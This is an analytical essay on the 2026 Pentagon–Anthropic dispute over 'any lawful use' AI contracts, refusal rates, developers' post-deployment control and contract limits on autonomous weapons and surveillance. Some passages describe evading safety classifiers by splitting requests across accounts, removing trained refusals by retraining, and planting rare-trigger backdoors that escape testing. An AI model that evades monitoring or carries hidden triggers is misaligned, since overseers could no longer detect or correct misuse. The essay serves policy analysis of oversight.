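In his memorandum, Hegseth issued orders based on the belief in a race. He told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and set up seven projects, each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. One, Agent Network, covers AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

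Officials must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and Hegseth made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He ordered the Pentagon to measure how much its staff use each AI system and to base funding mainly on those figures. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face budget reviews. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.

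Hegseth also wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment is the effort to make a model reliably follow human intentions. He offered no evidence for the comparison, and it is hard to see how one comparison could cover both logistics software and weapons. Scharre warned in 2021 that belief in a race could lead states to cut corners on testing. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", which could mean doing the tests faster or doing fewer of them.

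In his order on contracts, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In the same paragraph, he banned models with ideological "tuning" and called for benchmarks of objectivity within 90 days.

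The clause leaves the law as the only limit, but some restraints on the Pentagon are department policy. One is Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before use. The Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements, and that power appears to cover the directive. There is no public sign that the board has used its power in this way.

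### Who answers for the use of force?

The Pentagon argues on principle that decisions about war belong to people whom voters can remove. When Hegseth broke with Anthropic in February 2026, he accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", in a statement that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes in full. Voters elect the president, who appoints the defense secretary, and Congress, which can question the secretary and cut his budget, but they don't elect Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

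The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, told a federal appeals court in April that companies should not dictate the terms of war, according to *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

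Gantt (2026) makes a more persuasive version of this argument in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*. He agrees with Anthropic's restrictions and calls the government's response an abuse of power, but he thinks elected representatives should set such limits. He argues that a company's limits are fragile because a new chief executive or impatient shareholders could drop them. They can also relieve Congress of pressure to pass a law. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, voters would have learned less about how the government meant to use AI.

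Anthropic's defenders can answer that a supplier's refusal to sell is not a veto, because the government can still buy elsewhere. Nobody in the lawsuit disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. This answer was weaker in early 2026, when Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

The Talking Points Memo essay *Anthropic’s Fight With the Pentagon* offers a deeper reply, arguing that elections and laws have never been the only checks on power. Democracies also rely on many people who can say no, such as an officer who refuses an unlawful order or an engineer who declines to build something. A model that does the work of many analysts replaces people who might have objected, and an "any lawful use" clause removes the developer's ability to object too.

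The comparison with the officer is imperfect. Officers may refuse unlawful orders, but they can face a court martial if they judge wrongly. Anthropic also ruled out uses that might be lawful, and it faced no such court. Gantt has the stronger argument about who should decide in the long run. But his preferred answer requires a law that Congress has not passed, and until it does, "any lawful use" lets the Pentagon set most of the limits itself.

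### Refusals during an operation

Michael made the practical case at a technology summit in Washington in March 2026. He said he had been alarmed to find dozens of restrictions in AI contracts covering the commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America. Planners could not use the model for an operation that might lead to explosions. If someone broke the terms, he said, the model could in theory "just stop in the middle of an operation" (iTnews, *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*).

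A commander might worry that a model will refuse a request during a missile attack. Headquarters staff might be using it to combine reports and rank the threats, and if it refused because a request mentioned killing, they would lose time they could not make up. Michael also told the District Court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of their restrictions. A commander facing an incoming hypersonic missile would not have time to make that call.

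Michael's account, though, conflates the contract's restrictions with the model's refusals. A breach of contract does not make a deployed model stop, and Anthropic had no means of stopping it. A refusal learned in training can interrupt an operation, but an "any lawful use" clause does not change that training. The Pentagon has to find such refusals by testing the model before an operation, and ask the developer for a different model if there are too many.

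The complaint about dozens of restrictions was also much weaker by the time of the break, because Anthropic had agreed to drop all but two. Neither of the remaining two stopped a planner from using Claude to prepare an attack that people would carry out. The call for an exception remains the Pentagon's best example, but a contract could define exceptions in advance, such as defence against incoming missiles. A language model would also be a strange choice for aiming the interceptor.

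Training a model never to decline also removes a useful safeguard. If a tired officer pastes in the wrong coordinates, a model that flags the request might prevent a disaster.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In documents that The Intercept obtained, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase appears in amendment P00003, which expanded OpenAI's July 2025 agreement (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

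Whether OpenAI agreed to it is disputed. The company says it never did. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document seemed to be an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft.

Other evidence suggests that the document was the signed version. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. Both parties also signed a separate paper on 6 February 2026 indicating that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day, though the accepted text could have been a later one without the phrase. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon at first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation because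 the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter.

Biddle therefore establishes that the Pentagon made the request, but not whether it was met. The request is also ambiguous, because a refusal rate is the share of all requests a model refuses, whether mistakenly or sensibly. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests and refuses 55, of which 50 are legitimate and five are unlawful. Its refusal rate is 5.5%. Correcting every mistake would lower the rate to 0.5%, because the model would still refuse the five unlawful requests. It could reach zero only by complying with those too. A contract that specified a low refusal rate for legitimate requests would give the military what it needs without rewarding compliance with unlawful ones.

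### One supplier's terms

The Pentagon's third objection is to being bound by any single company's rules. Michael said at the summit that the Pentagon would not "let any one company dictate" policies that go beyond what Congress has passed. An army that used five models under five usage policies would have to teach its staff which model they could use for which task. One developer's rule could also bind people who had never dealt with the company, if they used its model through an integrator's product.

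Michael extended this objection from the contract to the model itself. He told a podcast that he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with a model that had Anthropic's "policy bias". He said Boeing could use it for commercial jets but not for fighters, because he did not trust what it might produce (Albergotti, 2026, *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*).

He gave no example of a weapon design that Claude had spoiled. Every developer's training choices affect how its model behaves, and the government conceded in the District Court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the Pentagon is worried about hidden preferences, it needs to test every supplier's model and ask how each company trained it. It took a step towards this in October 2026, when it issued contract templates that let officials ask for information about training, evaluations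 and safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The templates serve a policy against ideological bias, but the same information could help officials predict refusals.

The usual remedy for dependence on one company is to use several. Hegseth's memorandum already requires systems in which the Pentagon can replace a component without the main contractor's help. With such systems, the Pentagon could reject a supplier's restrictions and lose only that supplier.

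The Pentagon has also accepted some restrictions. OpenAI says the department understands the contract's limit on domestic surveillance to prohibit deliberately tracking Americans, even with data bought from commercial sellers. If so, the Pentagon does not object to every limit a supplier asks for, though officials may distinguish limits that restate the law from limits that add to it.

The demand for unrestricted use has spread beyond the armed forces. Mint's *US drafts strict guidelines for AI companies after Pentagon's clash with Anthropic* describes draft rules for civilian contracts that would require AI companies to grant the government an irrevocable licence for all legal purposes. A tax office or health agency has no combat operation for a model to interrupt, so the argument about lives in battle cannot justify those rules. They seem to rest instead on the view that the government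 should never accept a supplier's conditions.

### How China and Israel obtain commercial AI

China's armed forces can avoid negotiating with a supplier by using open-weight models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the military's main research academy, had adapted Meta's Llama 13B into ChatBIT, a tool for military questions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the Chinese military was not authorised to use the model. But Meta had published the weights, so it could not stop the researchers. The report did not establish that military units had used ChatBIT in operations.

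Chinese developers are also less able to refuse their own government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a company that publicly defied the armed forces could not expect a Chinese court to protect it as the District Court protected Anthropic. This gives some weight to the American worry that only one side's suppliers impose conditions. Chinese forces may still not get everything they want. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* collects the obstacles that Chinese defence experts describe, and warns that the two militaries' progress is difficult to compare.

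Israel rents much of its commercial computing from American companies and has bargained over the terms. Under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion, Google and Amazon have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the contract bars the companies from suspending Israel's access, even if its use breaks their terms of service. This protects Israel more directly than an "any lawful use" clause, because it limits how the supplier can respond to a breach. Google has said the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work.

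Israel had no protection against Microsoft withdrawing its services. In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review and in September disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by an Israeli defence ministry unit. It could do this because the services ran in its own data centres, whereas Meta had no way to switch off a copy of Llama in Beijing.

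## What can a developer still see or stop after handing over a model?

What a developer can see or stop after a transfer depends mostly on who runs the computers that hold the model. Microsoft could disable services for an Israeli defence unit because they ran in its data centres, while Meta had no control over a copy of Llama in Beijing. Much of the military use of commercial AI falls between these cases.

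The table below compares four arrangements. A public service is an assistant, such as the ordinary version of ChatGPT or Claude, that runs on computers the developer owns or rents. In a supervised government cloud, officials use a model hosted in a remote data centre while the developer runs its own safety software around it. In a classified installation, the armed force and its contractors run the model on a network the developer cannot enter. An open-weight model runs on any computer where someone installs a copy.

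| | Public service | Supervised government cloud | Classified installation | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained refusals** | Survive; developer sets them | Survive; developer sets them | Survive; developer sets them before delivery | Survive only if the operator leaves them in |
| **Safety classifiers** | Developer runs them | Developer runs and updates them | Operator or its contractors run any that remain | None, unless the operator adds some |
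| **Logs** | Developer holds them | Unclear how much the developer can read | Operator or its contractors hold them | Operator holds any that it keeps |
| **Updates** | Developer makes them at any time | Developer makes them, perhaps with the operator's approval | Developer trains a new model; operator decides whether to install it | Operator decides alone |
| **Power to shut off** | Developer | Developer and cloud host, within the contract | Operator and its contractors | Operator |

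The entries for the supervised cloud are based on OpenAI's account of its agreement with the Pentagon, and those for the classified installation are based on the court record on Claude. Other contracts may divide these powers differently.

### The developer's own service

A request typed into a public assistant goes to the developer's computers. One classifier can check the request before the model answers, and another can check the answer before the user reads it. The developer can store the exchange, close the user's account, or replace the model for every user at once.

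An intelligence analyst might try to use a model on a public service to build files on thousands of Americans who attended protests. If a classifier flags the requests, the developer's staff can read them and cut the analyst off the same day. Anthropic says it has shut down cyberattacks in which attackers backed by the Chinese Communist Party tried to misuse Claude.

A company that runs the computers may still not notice misuse. The analyst could split the job into small requests that look like ordinary research and spread them over several accounts. Microsoft could have cut off Unit 8200 at any time, but did so only after journalists reported what the unit was storing.

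### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

Anthropic has almost none of these powers over a copy of Claude that the Pentagon runs. In its August 2026 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company's role in deployment ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. After that, Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. It also cannot read the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitoring software records, and the software cannot intervene. The usage policy is a contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

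If the analyst sent the same requests to Claude Gov, the model might refuse some of them, and the analyst could reword those. The monitoring software might record high scores, and somebody at the Pentagon or one of its contractors might read them. Anthropic would learn nothing unless someone told it.

Nearly all of these technical facts come from Anthropic. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of its public sector business, set out most of them in a declaration to the court, and the company's chief science officer supplied another. The court called Anthropic's limited role in deployment "undisputed" and the evidence that it has no technical means to access or control a deployed model "unrebutted". Both words mean that the government did not contradict the company, which is weaker proof than an inspection by a neutral engineer. When the court considered the claim that the Pentagon had acted unreasonably,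 it treated Ramasamy's declaration only as background, because officials did not have it when they made their decision.

There are still good reasons to believe Anthropic's account. The government badly needed evidence of a hidden way into Claude and was better placed than anyone else to find it, because Claude was running on government networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment, referred to an audit of Anthropic's technology for malicious or unintended intrusions. The government's lawyers never claimed that the audit found any. Michael's assessment warned of "backdoors", but the lawyers did not argue that it put Anthropic's account in dispute. Their own argument relied on Ramasamy's description of how the Pentagon tests each model.

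The order is good evidence about one product on one customer's systems, but other classified installations may work differently. A different contract could give a developer access to logs or scores.

### Sabotage and enforcement

Michael's assessment warned of a remote shutdown during an operation and of "drift", in which the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Neither is possible with a static model that the company cannot access. Isolating the model protects the Pentagon from remote sabotage, but it also prevents Anthropic from stopping a use that breaks its terms.

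A supplier could still hide a modification in a model before delivering it. As a fallback, the government's lawyers argued that a new version might contain a change that the Pentagon had not approved and would struggle to detect. The District Court pointed to the tests that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers already run on each new Claude model. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. The Pentagon also controls when a new model goes into service, and it offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted flaw.

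That settled the point in court, but testing cannot rule out a rare behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every 100,000 requests. A test with 10,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of triggering the fault, while a million requests in service would trigger it about ten times. A saboteur could choose an even rarer trigger, such as a particular phrase. This is a reason to test every supplier's models thoroughly. The court pointed out that many suppliers of defence software could try to hide unwanted functions in an update.

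Anthropic would find it hard to enforce its terms in the analyst's case. It would first need to hear about the files from a contractor, a whistleblower or a journalist. It would then need proof, which would probably be secret. It could then complain to the Pentagon or to the contractor that had accepted the usage policy, and perhaps sue. The analyst could keep using Claude throughout.

The company's main remaining way to apply pressure would be to withhold its next model. Nobody can update a Claude model in place, so the Pentagon would fall behind if Anthropic stopped delivering new ones. That would matter because the department's head has ordered officials to deploy the newest models within 30 days of release. But the pressure would build slowly, and it would work only while rival developers had nothing as good to offer.

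Even asking about a use can be risky for a supplier. In his assessment, Michael faulted Anthropic's leadership for questioning the use of Claude in an operation. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to a company that supplies operational software to the Pentagon. The government's record did not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task or objected to the task itself. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. If a developer cannot see any logs, talking to contractors is one of the few ways it can find out what its model is doing, but it has a reason not to ask if it expects the Pentagon to treat a question as hostile.

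### Who switched Claude off

Federal agencies could shut off their own access to Claude during the dispute without Anthropic's help. On 27 February 2026, after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, announced that it was suspending Anthropic's models on its USAi platform. The Office of Personnel Management blocked its staff's access, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security later told staff to set up firewall blocks. The District Court describes all these steps.

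The Pentagon depended on Claude and allowed itself up to six months to stop using it. The installed models would presumably have kept running without Anthropic, so the Pentagon would have needed the company mainly for support and the legal right to use Claude.

The operator and its contractors also decide what the model can access. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It ran on top of existing software in tightly controlled parts of a classified environment and had no connection to "effectors", the systems that carry out an action such as firing a weapon.

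This limit may protect people better than a refusal does, because a model with no connection to a weapon cannot fire it, no matter how someone words the request. But only the operator controls this limit. An integrator could connect Claude to another database or tool without changing the model's weights, and Anthropic, which cannot see the prompts, would have no direct way of knowing. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the appeals court in April, argues that the Pentagon should have considered such "operational controls" before banning the company.

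### Training travels with the model

Training is the one protection a developer can send along with a model. When Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain requests, that tendency becomes part of the model's weights, so it still works on a network that Anthropic cannot access or monitor.

Anthropic can also vary this training by customer. In its March 2026 decision, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the California court noted that Claude Gov has different safeguards from the civilian models and can analyse documents marked "Top Secret". Anthropic could train a later version to refuse more or fewer requests, but the Pentagon would test that version and could decline to install it. Between deliveries, only the Pentagon controls the installed model.

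Trained refusals are a poor way to enforce a usage policy, though, because a request often does not show its purpose. If an analyst asks a model to match two lists of telephone numbers, the task looks the same whether the numbers belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters, unless something in the lists shows whose they are. Whether a use breaks Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance also depends on how many people's numbers the analyst matches, and a model that handles each request separately cannot add them up. A model that refused every such request would be useless for legitimate intelligence work.

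Restrictions trained into Claude helped decide a court case in September 2026, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate Pentagon ban on the model. The majority cited Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national security work that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted under the contract.

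The California court asked what Anthropic could do to a model after delivery and found that it could do nothing, while the appeals court considered what the company builds in beforehand. The appeals court also applied a different law, under which a supplier can count as a risk if it "manipulates" a product's design, whatever its motive.

While the ruling stands, that reading could make it dangerous for a supplier to keep any control, including a shut-off switch. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* infers that the government could now designate a software company because the company can send out updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. Lawyers advising contractors drew this inference, and the government may never use the law so broadly. The ruling may change, since Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, according to the Civil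 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

### OpenAI's supervised cloud

OpenAI says it kept the kind of technical control that Anthropic lacked. In a statement published after it reached its agreement for classified networks in February 2026, OpenAI says it retains full discretion over its "safety stack", the safety programs that run around the model. It says it will run and update the classifiers, and will not supply models without safety training or with the "guardrails off". The Pentagon can use the models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices, such as a drone that carries its own copy.

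The company also plans to have engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop", a phrase OpenAI's statement does not define. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

OpenAI argues that this protects its restrictions better than the approach of rivals that removed safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. The court record supports part of that criticism. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was purely contractual, and Claude Gov's monitoring could not block anything. But Claude Gov kept some of its trained protections. Anthropic's policy also ruled out two uses that might be lawful, whereas OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes" subject to conditions.

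If the analyst used OpenAI's model, a classifier might flag the requests, and OpenAI says it could then adjust the classifier to catch similar ones. The purpose of a request would be as hard to determine with a classifier as with a trained refusal. A classifier has the advantage that its developer can design it to look for patterns across many exchanges, if it has access to the logs.

Limits on who may use a model are much easier to check than limits on what it may be used for. OpenAI says the Pentagon has affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. A developer that can see which organisations hold accounts can enforce that rule without knowing what anyone typed. The ban on deliberately tracking Americans is harder to enforce because evidence of a violation would be in the requests and in what officials do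 with the answers.

Running a model in the cloud does not by itself give the developer any control. Claude reached the Pentagon partly through Amazon's cloud, and Anthropic still had no access to it. OpenAI's control depends on whether its staff can read the classifiers' results, change the classifiers and block requests inside the secret part of the cloud. The choice of host was still unsettled when the deal was announced. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that OpenAI was not yet available on the Amazon cloud that the government uses.

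Outside evidence confirms only parts of this design. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* cites reports by the New York Times and Axios that, under the agreement, OpenAI has the right to build technical safeguards and its models will run only on cloud networks. Contract documents obtained by The Intercept confirm the plan to place engineers inside military commands, but the government blacked out the section on oversight. None of this evidence establishes that the classifiers are running on a classified network, that they can block a request there, or that OpenAI can read the logs.

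In the leaked memo for which he later apologised, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", according to the District Court. He runs a competitor and was writing within hours of losing the Pentagon's business, so his opinion is not independent either.

The engineers may prove more useful than the software, because a person working beside military staff can learn what an answer is for. But secrecy rules would limit what that person could pass on. An engineer who discovered the analyst's files could not simply describe them to colleagues without clearances, and certainly could not tell the public. It would also be awkward for the engineer to report a customer they were there to help.

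If OpenAI's description is accurate, the company has more technical power over its model than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. It could in principle block a request during an operation, which is close to what Michael feared from Anthropic. Yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI and banned Anthropic. The blacked-out section may prevent OpenAI from blocking anything without permission, or the Pentagon may be less concerned about whether a supplier has this power than about whether the supplier would use it. The District Court found that after the government dropped its claim about hidden access, "trust" was the only factor specific to Anthropic that the government still relied on.

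### Open-weight models in military use

The developer of an open-weight model gives up these powers when it publishes the weights, before it knows who will use them. ChatBIT, a military tool that Chinese researchers built from Meta's Llama, shows how little a licence can then do. The researchers did not need an account, and they did not have to send their prompts through Meta's computers or tell the company what they were building. Reuters found out because the researchers had described the work in academic papers. A military unit that kept its work secret could do the same without Meta knowing.

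Open-weight models also come with trained refusals, but further training can weaken or remove them. The operator can do this training itself, whereas the Pentagon had to ask OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates". The analyst's agency could train an open-weight model on examples of the files it wanted and run it with no classifier and no log.

The Pentagon has begun to buy from companies that make such models, including Nvidia and Reflection, two of the suppliers it signed up for its classified networks in May 2026. The dispute with Anthropic makes the attraction easy to see. A supplier cannot withdraw a model whose weights its customer already holds, so a commander need not worry that the company will change its mind during a war. An agreement with the developer can still be useful because it can include engineering help and early access to new versions.

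This independence also gives the operator work that a developer would otherwise do. If researchers find that a published model gives dangerously wrong answers to certain requests, its developer can release a corrected version and warn people about the old one, but it cannot replace the copies already in use and may not know where they are. An armed force that has altered its copy would have to learn of the problem, check whether its copy still has the fault, install the new version and repeat its own training and tests.

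One advantage of open weights for oversight is that researchers outside the company and the government can examine them. A university laboratory can download the same model that an army starts from, look for harmful behaviour and publish what it finds. It cannot do that with Claude Gov, because Anthropic does not publish the weights. However, the laboratory's findings might no longer hold for the army's copy after the army had trained it on secret data.

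## Can contract terms limit what a military does with a model?

A developer that cannot see how the military uses its model, or switch the model off, can still attach legally binding conditions to the sale. Anthropic and the Pentagon thought such conditions important enough to fight over. But a supplier enforces them by objecting, making legal claims or threatening to withdraw, and it can do none of these until it learns of a breach.

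### What a usage policy does in law

A usage policy becomes binding when a customer accepts it as part of a contract. If the customer then uses the model in a way the policy prohibits, the supplier can object and, depending on the contract, claim compensation or stop supplying the model.

Companies often limit what the US government does with their products. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that when an agency buys commercial software in the ordinary way, it starts from the seller's standard terms. The agency can ask for wider rights, but the seller may refuse or charge more for them.

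The Pentagon instead made its July 2025 awards through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules. The two sides can agree to almost any terms, so the strength of a usage policy depends on what the supplier was able to negotiate.

The route also affects what a supplier can do about a breach. Under an ordinary federal contract, the Contract Disputes Act lets the supplier bring a claim. The supplier usually has to keep working in the meantime, and normally gets money if it wins. The Act does not cover other transactions, so a supplier using one has only the procedures it negotiated, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026).

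A claim of this kind may take months or years, which is too slow to stop ongoing misuse. Ending supply could be quicker, but it also cuts off every legitimate user and may not be possible in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

A contract also binds only those who sign it. If a developer sells through an integrator, the integrator may have accepted the usage policy while the armed force promised the developer nothing. The developer would then have to pursue the integrator, its own business partner, over something the armed force did.

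A developer may never find out whether a military has broken its terms. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. He said he did not know. A supplier that does not know whether its tools were involved cannot begin to make a claim for breach of contract. Amodei's answer is not evidence that Claude was involved or that the strike broke Anthropic's terms.

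The threat of losing a supplier may not deter a forbidden use if the supplier is unlikely to discover it or is easy to replace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the use is worth 10 to an operator and keeping the supplier is worth 50. If the supplier has a 10% chance of finding out, the expected loss is 5, so an operator weighing only these values would go ahead. The chance would have to exceed 20% to deter it. If a rival model is ready to take over, keeping the supplier might be worth only 10, and even certain discovery would only cancel out the gain.

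Clear contract wording can restrain a military customer even when the supplier cannot see how its model is used. A military lawyer who reads a clear ban may advise against a use that no outsider would ever discover, and an officer may not want to sign an order that plainly breaks a contract.

### How three suppliers worded their limits

The terms of the three best-known suppliers are only partly public. Anthropic's limits are known from its statements and the court record, and OpenAI has published extracts from its contract. The Information, a technology news site, reported Google's terms, citing a person familiar with the deal. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quote the main passages.

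| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General permission** | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "all lawful purposes" | "any lawful government purpose" |
| **Autonomous weapons** | No use in fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "should not be used" for them without appropriate human oversight and control |
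| **Surveillance of Americans** | No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "should not be used" for mass domestic surveillance |
| **Safety settings** | Anthropic trains refusals in before delivery | OpenAI claims "full discretion" over them | Google helps to adjust them at the government's request |

Anthropic asked for contract terms prohibiting certain uses of its model. A prohibited use would breach the contract even if it was legal, which is why the Pentagon complained that a company was overruling it.

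OpenAI agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, with stated limits on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's summary describes the weapons limit as a flat ban on directing autonomous weapon systems. The published contract language is narrower and applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit on high-stakes decisions has the same condition. In a court dispute, the contract would count for more than the summary.

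A contract term that repeats existing law can give the developer a legal claim it would not otherwise have. OpenAI could not normally sue over a violation of a stranger's rights under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. But if its contract requires the Pentagon to respect those rights, OpenAI can claim a breach of contract.

OpenAI also says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so the Pentagon could not widen its permissions by changing them. This would matter because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives without asking Congress. The published text only partly supports the claim. It dates one policy, citing the January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, but Washington Technology notes that whether later changes would apply depends on wording OpenAI has not released.

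Google's reported clause is weaker still. In it, the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" certain purposes. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that this wording only signals that such uses are unwelcome and does not make them a breach. Google might argue that "the parties agree" makes the clause a promise, but the same contract denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

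A supplier's duty to adjust safety settings may matter more than the other contract terms. A supplier whose contract only weakly limits military use could still train its model to refuse certain requests, or run a filter that blocks them. Google has agreed to help the government change such settings. The Pentagon's disputed request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", which both sides call a draft, would have had a similar effect.

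The suppliers also use different words for the role of people. "Human oversight" of a weapon implies only that someone can watch it and step in. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily put a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. "Human responsibility", the phrase OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used when he announced his company's deal, is looser. The Decoder observed that a government can assign responsibility after a weapon has fired, even if nobody intervened beforehand.

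### A drone strike with a one-minute veto

Suppose an armed force uses a model to rank targets for a group of drones. The ranking appears on an operator's screen, and a drone attacks the top target unless the operator objects within a minute. The model runs in a data centre, while the drones carry simpler software for steering and aiming. One night the operator is dealing with a radio fault and doesn't look at the screen. A drone destroys a lorry that turns out to be carrying civilians.

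This would probably breach Anthropic's terms. The drone needed no human action after somebody activated it, which is the usual test for an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon could answer that a weapon a person can stop is not "fully" autonomous. But The Decoder reads Anthropic's position as requiring a person to take an active part in the decision, and it is hard to describe someone who simply doesn't stop the drone as doing that.

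OpenAI's published terms might well allow the system. The clause applies only if a law or policy requires human control, and Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon could argue that a commander exercised that judgment when choosing the area, the kinds of target and the one-minute limit. It could add that the model did not "independently" direct anything as long as an operator could object.

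OpenAI would have other grounds for objecting. Its contract requires rigorous testing of such systems in realistic conditions, and a good test would include an operator who is busy with something else. The company's classifiers might also block the ranking, if they can do so on a classified network. OpenAI's software would then prevent a use that the contract permits, and the published extracts do not make clear which would prevail. The promise that OpenAI's models will run only in the cloud would not give the company grounds to object, because the model in this case never leaves the data centre.

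Google's clause covers the case most directly, since it mentions "target selection", but it would probably do the least to limit it. The Pentagon could call the one-minute window appropriate oversight, and on Bullock's reading even a use without any oversight would not be a breach. If the model refused to rank the targets, Google would have to help change the settings on request.

A rule that required only human responsibility would permit the strike on the lorry, because the commander who launched the drones could accept responsibility for it the next morning.

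Whether a minute is long enough depends on how much the operator has to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The group argues that an operator needs at least a few seconds to think, or they will approve targets without judging them. A minute for one target easily meets that standard, but if 20 targets appear at once, the operator has only three seconds for each. A contract could set a minimum time per target, or require the operator's approval instead of only allowing an objection. Neither requirement appears in the terms that the three suppliers have published or that journalists have reported.

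### Personal data that anyone can buy

The dispute over surveillance is largely about data the government can buy. Data brokers sell personal information, such as records of people's phone movements and purchases. Warren wrote that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets, including personal data on Americans.

American law does not clearly forbid the government from buying personal data without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's long-term location records from a phone company. It did not decide whether the government needs one for records that anyone can buy. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for purchased data. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to restrict such purchases, but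 it died in the Senate. There are therefore serious arguments both for treating these purchases as lawful and for extending *Carpenter* to cover them.

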